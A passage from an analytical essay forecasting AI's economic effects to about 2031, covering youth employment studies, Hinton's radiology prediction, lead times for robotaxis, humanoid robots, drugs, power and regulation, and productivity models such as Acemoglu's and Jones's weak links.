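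There is even less evidence that AI has changed firms' earnings. Tinkoff and colleagues report that the share of large organisations using AI agents widely, beyond a pilot, rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Yet only 37% of all respondents thought AI had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, about the same as the year before. A flat share could hide a growing effect, because a firm that gained 1% last year and 3% this year counts the same in both years. But the share reporting a significant effect of at least 5% of earnings also stayed at about 6%, so any hidden growth is probably modest. Most firms would also struggle to measure AI's contribution, so many of these answers must be guesses.

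### Are young workers losing out?

The most discussed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms employing over 26 million Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP records of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. It sorted their occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how much language models could help with their tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10% in the other three.

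For every 100 young people in jobs exposed to AI in 2022, there were 89 in 2026. If these jobs had kept pace with other occupations, there would have been 110. The latest AI100 panel cited this gap as 19%, because 89 is 19% less than 110. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in other occupations. The rest is a decline that came mainly from firms hiring fewer beginners, with little change in how many people left, so the figure doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs.

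Older workers in the same occupations show no such gap. Employment in the sample grew about 6% across all ages, and about 4% even in the group most exposed to AI. AI has therefore had no visible effect on total American employment so far.

Several details are consistent with AI causing the gap. The gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, while AI was improving quickly. The declines occurred mostly in occupations where people use Claude to do tasks for them, with little or no decline where people mostly use it as a helper. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computing jobs.

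Even so, they call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused them. The gap shrinks when they compare occupations with similar education levels, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. Economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, according to Fortune (2026), but the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked.

#### The case for blaming remote work

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) offers a stronger rival explanation, remote work. Beginners need more supervision than experienced staff and learn a lot by watching them, as The Irish Times' *What if remote working, not AI, is to blame* (2026) explains. When a team works from home, beginners are harder to train, so firms may prefer to hire people who already know the job. This would hurt young programmers but not young cooks, just as AI would.

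To separate the effects of AI and remote work on junior hiring, Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They estimated how much the change in junior hiring depends on an occupation's exposure to AI and on how much of its work people can do from home. When they included both factors in the same estimate, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

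Comparing programmers with cooks can't separate the effects of AI and remote work, because programmers score high on both measures and cooks score low on both. Only occupations where the two scores differ can help, such as bank clerks, whose paperwork AI could do but who have to be at the counter. If there are few of these, the result depends heavily on how well each cause is measured, because when two causes are closely related, the effects of both tend to be attributed to the one measured more accurately. Lambert and Schindler tried several other measures and still found an effect of remote work. But it is easier to tell whether a job can be done from home than whether AI is doing part of it, so their method could still understate AI's role.

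The timing favours remote work as the explanation for the start of the decline. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began falling in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, so AI can't have caused the initial fall, though it could have caused what came later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that by November 2022 the exposed occupations were back at roughly their position before the pandemic, and that they have since fallen below it. The gap they find also persists when they control for remote work, partly with data that Lambert and Schindler gave them.

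The studies also measure different things. Lambert and Schindler looked at the junior share of new hires up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted young people in jobs up to June 2026. Remote work and AI may both have contributed, and remote work may have helped AI have its effect. Forked Lightning argues that remote work broke junior jobs into separate written tasks, which are easier to automate.

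Joshua Mask, an economist at Temple University, also looked at both causes and found no consistent harm to new workers in occupations exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026). Using a national survey, Anthropic found that the rate at which young people start jobs in exposed occupations had fallen 14% since 2022, but the result was barely statistically significant. Their unemployment rate was flat, but that rate doesn't count graduates who give up looking for work and return to university.

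#### No effect in Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked Danish workers and employers whether they used AI chatbots and linked the answers to government registers of everyone's earnings and working hours. They then compared how earnings and hours changed for users and non-users. An earlier version of the study covered 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations.

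Most employers had adopted chatbots, and workers said the tools made them more productive. But chatbots had no effect on earnings or hours, for individuals or whole workplaces. The estimates rule out changes larger than 2% two years after adoption, including in early-career jobs. Chatbot users did reorganise their tasks and change occupations more often.

This is better evidence about individual workplaces than anything in the American studies, because Humlum and Vestergaard know who used AI, while the ADP study only measures which occupations could use it. But the Danish method compares adopters with everyone else, so it misses anything that affects both groups. If Danish firms all hired fewer graduates because they expected AI to take over the work, users and non-users would change together and the comparison would show no effect. The surveys behind the first version also date from late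 2023 and 2024, when most people had chatbots and few had agents.

New data could largely settle whether remote work or AI is the main cause. If it is remote work, junior hiring should recover at firms that order their staff back to the office, and the gap should stop widening once the amount of remote work stabilizes. If it is AI, the gap should keep growing as models improve, and it should appear in jobs that AI can do but that people can't do from home. The best evidence would come from a large employer that gave AI to a randomly chosen set of its offices and recorded how many junior staff each office hired.

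AI has probably reduced hiring of beginners in a few American occupations, by an unknown amount that may well be much less than 19%. Remote work alone can't easily explain why the gap has widened since 2025. Nothing so far resembles mass unemployment, and Anthropic estimates that its method would detect a rise in unemployment of about one percentage point among the workers most exposed to AI.

### Why hospitals still employ radiologists

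In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The prediction had a deadline and concerned a single profession, so we can learn more from it than from most failed predictions.

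Hinton didn't specify what AI would do better, but judged by narrow tests of capability, he was nearly right. In 2017 a Stanford team reported that its program CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. By 2025, American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology.

The first problem was reliability on real work. Most of these products answer one question about one kind of image, while a radiologist reading a chest X-ray has to notice anything wrong, including things nobody asked about. The products also often did worse at hospitals whose scanners and patients differed from those in their training data.

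Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job. A study of three Vancouver hospitals in 2012 found that radiologists spent about 36% of their time on it and the rest on work such as talking to other doctors, performing procedures and teaching. If AI had taken over all the reading in 2021, as Hinton expected, radiologists would still have had nearly two-thirds of their work.

Adoption was also slower than he expected. About 30% of American radiologists used AI in 2020, according to a survey by the American College of Radiology. In a 2024 European survey the figure was 48%, up from 20% in 2018. Most of those who used it did so for help with particular tasks.

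Overall, however, demand for radiologists rose. *The algorithm will see you now* (2025), Deena Mousa's article in the magazine Works in Progress, reports that American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025, and that radiologists earned about $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to The New York Times. Demand for scans had grown faster than the supply of radiologists. Even reliable AI might have left employment unchanged, because doctors order more scans when reading them is quick and cheap.

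Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only the reading of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. A large Swedish trial of breast screening partly supports him. AI cut the number of readings radiologists had to do by 44% without missing more cancers. A forecast for 2026 that covered only this task would look quite good.

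The radiology case is weak evidence that similar claims about programmers or accountants will fail, because the programs of 2016 each did one task, while today's language models can work on many parts of the same job. Anyone making such a claim should still say what share of the working day AI would take over, and whether customers would buy more of the work if it became cheaper.

Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was also riskier than his forecast. An American doctor needs at least five years of training after medical school to become a radiologist. If hospitals had stopped accepting trainees in 2016, the supply of new radiologists would have ended in about 2021, during a shortage, and restarting it would have taken another five years.

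## Lead times for cars, robots, medicines, power and law

Anyone who wants more radiologists in 2031 has to start training them now, however good AI becomes. Many of the changes people expect from AI have similar lead times, because somebody must first build a factory, run a trial or get a permit. Adding up the shortest time each remaining step could take gives the earliest possible date for such a change. Where steps can overlap, only the longest counts. If the total runs past 2031, the change won't arrive by then, even if the AI is ready tomorrow.

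This method gives an earliest date, and most projects finish later. In McKinsey's *Where to next?* survey, experts on self-driving vehicles expected most uses to arrive one to two years later than experts had predicted in its 2023 survey.

### Robotaxis

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had 4,488 driverless vehicles in November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). They provide more than half a million paid rides a week, or about 16 per vehicle per day. Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) reports that the service operates in 15 American cities, and that in February it provided about 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas.

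Opening a city to driverless cars takes several steps. The cars first drive with a specialist behind the wheel, then without one but carrying only employees. They then carry members of the public from a waiting list, and finally anyone with the app. Freeways need separate testing. In Dallas and Houston, Waymo took about six months, from February to August 2026, to go from the waiting list to everyone.

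Regulators can also withdraw permission. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get around police cars holding up traffic. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo stopped freeway rides in every city. The ban will last until the company shows it has fixed the problem, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

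Similar incidents had already halted freeway rides from May to late July. Hubbard (2026) estimates in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's rides in California averaged 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% below June, then reached a record 357,000 a week in September. That was 50% more than in the previous September. The freeway pause probably explains part of the dip, though the state's data aren't enough to confirm it.

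Waymo can send new software to its whole fleet quickly, but the software may not solve the problem. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo updated how its cars respond to police hand signals two weeks before filing the recall, but a fix for closed freeway lanes was still unfinished. Federal investigators are also asking why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses, mostly after an update that should have prevented it.

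Waymo's overall safety record is good. By the company's own figures, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries over 270 million driverless miles to June 2026 than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, points out in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that the software and vehicles keep changing, so older versions drove many of those miles.

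#### What share of rides by 2027 and 2030?

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked more than 330 experts what share of American ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* describes how Dan Mayland, one of the panel's superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments), answered.

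Mayland first considered the wording, including whether the official definition of a driverless car might change before 2030. He then checked the starting figure, 0.27% in the last quarter of 2024, which covered only Waymo. Past technologies and Waymo's growth suggested that the share would double every year. At that rate, it would reach 2.2% in 2027 (0.27% × 2³) and 17.3% in 2030 (0.27% × 2⁶).

Finally, he imagined that his forecast had failed and asked why. The forecast would be too low if regulators were lenient and Tesla turned many existing cars into robotaxis with a software update. An accident and a political backlash could make it too high. One year without growth would halve his 2030 figure to about 8.6%.

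Goldman Sachs expected 35,000 robotaxis to provide about 8% of American rides in 2030, or roughly 4,400 cars for each percentage point. The table uses that ratio to convert the shares in the other forecasts into numbers of cars. The experts' figure for 2030 comes from Wladawsky-Berger (2025).

| Forecast | Share of US rides | Cars needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mayland, 2027 | 2.2% | 9,600 |
| Median LEAP expert, 2027 | 7.3% | 32,000 |
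| Goldman Sachs, 2030 | 8% | 35,000 |
| Mayland, 2030 | 17.3% | 76,000 |
| Median LEAP expert, 2030 | 20% | 88,000 |

At this ratio, Waymo's fleet provides about 1% of rides. Reaching Mayland's figure for 2027 would take roughly one more doubling of the fleet, which looks achievable. The experts' figure would require seven times as many cars within about a year, and I would need a very good reason to believe it.

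The 2030 forecasts from both Mayland and the experts require the fleet to keep doubling every year. If it grew by 50% a year instead, as Waymo's rides in California did, the share would be about 5%.

Tesla could make these numbers too low. According to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*, it had 420 driverless vehicles registered in Texas when its Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel, entered service in September. By mid-November it had 1,507, more than Waymo has there, though Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) notes that a registered car isn't necessarily carrying riders. Tesla also plans a building in Berlin that could produce up to a million Cybercabs a year from 2029.

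Tesla could grow faster still by using cars that people already own. Engadget's *Tesla plans to start selling Cybercabs by the end of the year* (2026) reports that the company hopes to let some customers' cars join its service in about the second quarter of 2027. But Tesla's cars had driven only about a million miles without a supervisor by September, and federal regulators are investigating whether the Cybercab meets their safety standards. It seems reasonable to expect between 5% and 20% of rides to be driverless in 2030.

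### Humanoid and household robots

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots manufacturers shipped in the first half of 2026. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists two estimates of the world total, 19,100 and 22,000, alongside a Chinese industry group's claim that China alone shipped over 30,000. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) cites another Chinese body's figure of more than 40,000. The figures may differ partly because manufacturers define "humanoid" differently. Agibot, the largest manufacturer, includes robots on wheels, while its rival Unitree thinks a humanoid needs legs.

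The research firm Counterpoint, which produced the figure of 22,000, expects more than 50,000 for the whole year, about three times as many as in 2025. But few of these robots do ordinary work. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown: 34% are for entertainment, 27% for research and producing training data, and 19% for guiding visitors in public places. Only 13% go to manufacturing and 5% to logistics.

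Mreža's *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica* (2026) describes an earlier Counterpoint forecast of more than 100,000 humanoids in total by 2027, which now looks likely. Counterpoint also expected logistics, manufacturing and the car industry to take 72% of the robots installed in 2027, but their share would have to roughly quadruple in a year to reach that. People seem to be buying humanoids as fast as Counterpoint expected, but for different purposes.

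One of the best-documented factory trials took place at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Over 11 months, humanoid robots from the American company Figure AI loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours. That is about one part every 50 seconds for about 26 hours a week, which is less than a full-time employee works. The robots did real work, but it was a single, repetitive task in a place that BMW controls.

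Humanoid robot makers plan to build far more robots than they now deliver. International Business Times' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026* (2026) reports that Tesla aims to build a million a year. Tesla had nearly 5% of the 2025 market, or about 800 robots, so its output would have to double about ten times. A new factory could achieve several of those doublings at once, as long as customers have a use for the robots. Boston Dynamics plans to build 30,000 a year and Figure AI 12,000, and these figures are more believable for 2031.

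Homes are harder for robots than factories because every kitchen is different and children and pets get in the way. 1X offers its household robot NEO for $20,000 or $499 a month. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried it in October 2025, a person with a headset controlled it remotely for every chore. Newer versions may need less help, but buyers still need to know which chores the robot finishes without an operator, and how often. Until someone publishes those figures for ordinary homes, sales will show little about what household robots can do.

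### Medicines

AI can propose a new drug in months, but people still have to take it in trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety in a small group, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in many more patients. A regulator then reviews the results.

*Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), from the trade association BIO and its partners, gives the average length and success rate of each step. The last column shows an illustrative fast schedule with no gaps between steps.

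| Step | Average length | Share that succeed | Fast schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% | 1 year |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% | 1.5 years |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% | 2 years |
| Review | 1.3 years | 91% | 8 months |

A compound that enters phase 1 in December 2026 and takes the average time would reach patients around mid-2037. On the fast schedule it would arrive in early 2032, just outside the five-year window. Multiplying the success rates gives it about an 8% chance of approval.

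Regulators may approve a cancer drug before its large final trial if it shrinks tumours in a small study, and ask for the rest of the evidence afterwards. AstraZeneca's lung-cancer drug osimertinib went from its first patient to American approval in about two years and eight months. At that pace, a compound first given to a patient today could reach the market in August 2029, which is the earliest plausible date. It would have to work unusually well in a disease with few other treatments.

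Nearly all the AI-designed medicines on sale by 2031 will therefore be ones already in trials. Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is among the most advanced. Takeda, which owns it, reported in December 2025 that the drug had beaten a placebo in two phase 3 trials, so it could well be on sale by 2028. Whether it counts as an AI drug is debatable, because its designers relied on physics simulations as well as machine learning. Anyone forecasting "the first AI-discovered drug" needs to decide beforehand whether such drugs count.

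Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, has a stronger claim to being discovered by AI, since AI helped choose both the molecule and the protein it acts on. In a phase 2 trial of 71 people with a fatal lung disease, published in 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out slightly more air after 12 weeks than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out slightly less. This is encouraging, but the groups were very small and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years.

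AI may also lower the failure rate of drugs in trials. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that, in a small sample, 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs had passed phase 1 but only about 40% had passed phase 2. If 85% passed phase 1 and success rates at later stages stayed at their historical averages, a drug's chance of approval would rise from 8% to 13%. Patients would get more drugs from the same number of trials, but each trial would take as long as before.

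### Electricity and chips

AI depends on infrastructure that is slow to build. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) projects that the world's data centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. The increase equals the annual output of about 60 large nuclear reactors running continuously. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert expected AI alone to use 7% of US electricity by 2030.

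A company can build a data centre in two or three years, but the agency says a new transmission line takes four to eight years in rich countries. It warned that this could delay about a fifth of planned data centres. Power stations also have to wait for a grid connection. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power projects completed in 2023 had typically taken almost five years from requesting a connection to producing electricity. At that pace, a project that requests a connection now would start producing electricity in late 2031.

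Companies can avoid the queue by putting gas turbines next to the data centre, but turbines also have waiting lists, and so does memory. Micron, an American memory-chip maker, said in December 2025 that it expected the shortage to last beyond 2026 and that its new Idaho factory would produce its first output in mid-2027. A memory factory approved today will supply little memory for AI before about 2030.

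Long lead times also make some of the future easier to predict, because much of the equipment for 2028 is already on order. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. It plans to spend $195–205 billion over the year, and significantly more in 2027 (International Business Times, *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*, 2026). Its filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031 (Rijo, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, 2026).

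Changing course would be expensive for Alphabet, so a sudden stop before 2028 is unlikely. But the company has spent more cash than it brought in for two quarters in a row and is borrowing to cover part of the shortfall. Lenders could become unwilling to keep funding it well before 2031.

### Legal duties with fixed dates

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, to manage risks, keep records and let people oversee the systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these duties now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

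Even a date set in law is an uncertain forecast, because legislators can change it. The duties for hiring and lending software were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them by 16 months. Another delay is possible, though it becomes less likely as each deadline approaches and companies finish preparing.

Large new laws take years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than six and a half years before the main high-risk duties will apply. At the same speed, a similar law proposed today would take full effect in 2033. Authorities that already have the necessary powers can act much faster. For example, California banned Waymo from its freeways six days after Waymo cars entered a construction zone.

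### Work that needs no factory or permit

Software and mathematics have almost none of these delays. A company that finishes a better AI model for programming can offer it to millions of customers the same day, and the programs it writes need no clinical trials. Data centre capacity still limits how many people can use the model at once. Individual programmers can start using it immediately, though firms take longer to adopt it.

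Mathematics is the purest example, because a proof is useful as soon as other people trust it, and a computer can check some proofs in minutes. AI has already produced new mathematical results, but official recognition takes longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute awards prizes for solving a few famous problems, but only once at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians generally accept the solution. The wait was seven years for the one problem solved so far. Mayland noticed these conditions when he forecast whether AI would help solve one of the problems by 2027, and put the chance at 2%. A forecaster who judged only AI's mathematical ability would have missed them.

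### Could AI shorten the lead times?

An obvious reply is that better AI will speed up the building, testing and approving too. It could find suitable patients, write applications and plan construction, and regulators could use it to read the results. How much this helps depends on how much of the lead time is work and how much is waiting. If W is the waiting, R is the rest and AI makes the rest s times faster, the new total is

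T = W + R/s

An average drug spends 10.5 years in trials and review. Suppose 6 of those years are spent treating patients and observing the results. If AI did everything else ten times faster, the total would fall to 6 + 4.5/10, or about 6.5 years, and a compound entering trials today would finish review in mid-2033. Even if AI reduced that other work to no time at all, the compound would not finish until the end of 2032.

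Adding people or machines can shorten some waits. A trial of a heart drug may need to record 600 heart attacks before its result is reliable. If 3% of patients have one each year, the trial takes two years with 10,000 patients and one year with 20,000. AI could help by identifying patients at higher risk, so that the trial reaches 600 heart attacks sooner.

Driverless cars benefit from larger fleets in the same way. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was less deadly than human drivers. A hundred cars would need more than a decade to drive that far. Waymo drove 33 million miles in California alone in the third quarter of 2026, so at that rate it could cover the distance there in about two years. Simulations can find many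 faults before the cars reach the road, but they include only the situations that a person or program has put in them.

Some delays in drug testing can't be shortened by enrolling more patients. Researchers must treat patients for a year to learn whether a psoriasis drug still works after a year, and they must follow patients for three years to find a side effect that takes that long to appear. They can sometimes measure an early sign instead, such as tumour shrinkage, and AI may discover better ones. But researchers first have to show that the early sign predicts later outcomes, which usually requires long studies.

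The COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence that lead times can fall dramatically. Pfizer and BioNTech went from their first human trial to emergency authorisation in the United States in less than eight months in 2020. They overlapped the trial phases, recruited tens of thousands of people and began manufacturing before they knew the vaccine worked. The result also came quickly because infections were so common. American regulators still required about two months of safety data for at least half the participants.

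Governments and companies did this without today's AI by spending a lot of money and accepting that it might be wasted. They could do it again for a power line or a cancer drug if they wanted to badly enough. AI might give them a reason to, but a forecast that depends on such a push should include the chance that nobody makes the effort.

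## Economic models of how fast large effects can follow

Some software can reach millions of customers in a day, while medicines take ten years. Nobody can add up the lead times of everything in an economy, so economists use models, which are equations linking what AI can do to totals such as output and employment. Models are poor at predicting dates because economists usually have to assume the pace of AI progress. They are more useful for working out what else would have to be true for a given forecast to hold, such as a claim that AI will double the size of the economy by 2031.

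### Acemoglu's calculation

In 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu published the best-known estimate of how much AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He relied on Hulten's theorem, which implies that if tasks that account for 5% of the economy become 10% cheaper, the whole economy's costs fall by 0.5%, so it can produce about 0.5% more with the same resources.

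Acemoglu took tasks exposed to AI to be 19.9% of the economy. He assumed that within ten years firms would find AI profitable in 23% of them, and that it would make those tasks 14.4% cheaper on average:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

That is a 0.66% gain in total factor productivity (TFP) over a decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. American TFP has recently grown by about 1% a year, so the difference would be hard to notice.

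All these inputs rest on evidence from before 2025. The 19.9% comes from ratings that Eloundou and colleagues made in early 2023. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, trace the sources of the others. The cost saving is a 27% saving in labour, averaged from early experiments on customer service and writing, multiplied by labour's share of costs. Aghion and Bunel put that share at 57%, which gives a total of 0.70% rather than 0.66%, a negligible difference.

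The 23% is the weakest input. It is the share of tasks in which AI was worth its price at the time of a study of computer vision (software that interprets images). Using it for the whole decade assumes that AI never gets cheaper. In the same study's projections, the share reaches about 50% in ten years if costs fall 22% a year, and about 80% if they halve every year.

Acemoglu's estimate of a 27% saving on each task has held up better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), productivity gains usually range from 20% to 60% in controlled studies and from 15% to 30% in most workplace experiments, so his estimate falls within both ranges. Replacing it with 15% or 30% gives a ten-year gain of about 0.4% or 0.8%.

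Aghion and Bunel's own central estimate is ten times Acemoglu's, mostly because they count 60% of the economy as exposed. The 60% comes from a study of the abilities that occupations need, which is a looser test than whether AI speeds up a particular task. They then apply a 40% saving, averaged from experiments on programming, writing and customer service. Those tasks suit AI unusually well, so the saving across a much broader set is probably smaller.

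*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gives a still higher estimate. In its experiment, people with AI were 1.81 times as productive as people without it. Newer models were also cutting the time per task by 8% a year. At that rate, a task should take 66% as long in five years as it does today. Dividing 1.81 by 0.66 gives about 2.75, a gain of 175%. The calculation shown multiplies that gain by 19.9% and 57%, but not by Acemoglu's 23%, and gets about 20%.

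The formula can't take 175% as the saving in labour, because a cost can't fall by more than 100%. Someone who works 2.75 times as fast needs 36% of the time, so the saving is 64%, which gives an answer of about 7%. The 20% figure would be right only if firms shifted heavily towards whatever AI had made cheap. The table uses a labour share of 57% throughout.

| Version | Exposed tasks | Share of those where AI pays | Saving or gain per task | Productivity gain over ten years |
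|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| The same, with cheaper AI | 19.9% | 50% | 27% | 1.5% |
| Aghion and Bunel, central | 60% | 50% | 40% | 6.8% |
| Aghion and Bunel, highest | 68% | 80% | 40% | 12.4% |
| *Scaling Laws*, as published | 19.9% | 100% | 175% | 20% |
| *Scaling Laws*, using time saved | 19.9% | 100% | 64% | 7% |

Most other estimates fall within this range. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a Penn Wharton Budget Model projection that AI will raise output by 1.5% by 2035, and an OECD projection that it will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth where exposure to AI is high. Even 1.3 points a year would make output per worker only about 7% higher after five years than it would have been without AI, a very welcome gain but not the transformation that AI companies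 talk about.

The formula leaves out new products and faster research, so Aghion and Bunel say their estimate may be a lower bound. They say it could also be too high, because the few large companies that control the data and computing power may keep out competitors who would have used AI better.

### What the slow steps do to the total

Hulten's theorem works for small changes. For large ones, what matters most is the work that AI doesn't do, like the waiting in drug trials. Suppose AI does a share s of some process, k times as fast as people did, while the rest takes as long as before. Then

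speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a report takes ten hours and AI does six hours of that work ten times faster. Those six hours shrink to 36 minutes and the other four remain, so the report takes 4.6 hours, a speed-up of about 2.2 times. An infinitely fast AI would still leave four hours, so the speed-up can never exceed 2.5 times. Raising the AI's share of the work to 90% helps far more than making it faster, since the whole process would run 5.3 times as fast at the original tenfold speed.

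The formula also gives a rough idea of how much work AI would have to take over to produce a given growth rate. Suppose the economy would otherwise grow 2% a year, and people whose tasks AI takes over move immediately to the remaining work.

| Growth each year for five years | Size of the economy, compared with 2% growth | Share of work AI must do, if infinitely fast | Share of work AI must do, if ten times faster |
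|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.1 times | 9% | 10% |
| 10% | 1.5 times | 31% | 35% |
| 30% | 3.4 times | 70% | 78% |

For comparison, Americans used generative AI in 5.7% of their working hours in August 2025, and AI does only part of the work in those hours. Growth of 4% therefore looks possible by 2031 if adoption goes well. Growth of 30% a year for five years would need AI to do most of the country's work, including much of the physical work. Less automation than these figures imply might be enough, because people can drop a slow step altogether or buy more of the things that AI makes cheaply.

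#### Charles Jones's weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, applies the same idea to the whole economy. He calls the slow tasks weak links because they limit total output. Software makes up about 2% of American output. If s is 2% and k is infinite, the formula gives 1.02, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a full model on this idea:

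Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, and Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below one, every task is essential, and if all but one were unlimited, total output would equal the amount of that one.

Jones and Tonetti first used the model to explain the past, and they estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Automation raises productivity because it moves work from people to machines, which improve faster. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, American businesses would have lost 87% of their TFP growth up to 2023. But the evidence on which tasks firms automated each year is shaky, because it came from asking ChatGPT's research tool,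 a method they call a "heroic measurement".

Jones and Tonetti then ran the model forward. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth speeds up for at least fifty years but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes and incomes become infinite in about 2060. Infinite income is impossible, so the second result means that the equations stop being useful around then. In both runs, automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation, but growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links. Jones and Tonetti label all these numbers preliminary.

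Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak, objects in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that even Jones's fastest scenario reaches only 13% growth by 2040. The blogger expects automation to come sooner than Jones assumes, and so expects growth of at least 30% by then. Jones's model takes the timing of automation as an input, so it can't settle this disagreement.

Weak links may delay AI's benefits more than its harms. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that damaging one link can do great harm, for example if someone uses an AI that is superhuman at programming to hack the financial system. AI could therefore cause large harms within five years even if growth stays ordinary.

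### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach similar conclusions without a mathematical model in *AI as Normal Technology*. They treat AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, in which invention, application and adoption happen at different speeds. Researchers can invent a better method in months, but turning it into a reliable product takes longer, and adoption takes longest. Faster invention doesn't speed up the other two stages by much, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects to take decades.

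Electrification is their main precedent. Early factories ran all their machines from one central shaft, turned by a water wheel or steam engine. Owners who switched to electric power but kept the shaft gained little. Larger gains began in the 1910s, when small motors let each machine run separately and owners could arrange them in the order of the work. According to Aghion and Bunel, productivity didn't rise until about thirty years after the invention.

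Companies that use AI already face some of the same trouble. The software company whose programmers doubled their output will have to reorganise its code reviews before it gets the full benefit.

The precedent is much less useful for choosing a date. Aghion and Bunel count thirty years from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s and conclude that the gains are due in the next few years. Counting from the release of ChatGPT instead would put the gains in the 2050s. They also use history to estimate the size of the gains. A wave like electricity in 1920s Europe would raise annual productivity growth by 1.3 percentage points, and one like computers and the internet in the United States after 1995 would raise it by 0.8. Both earlier boosts ended after about a decade.

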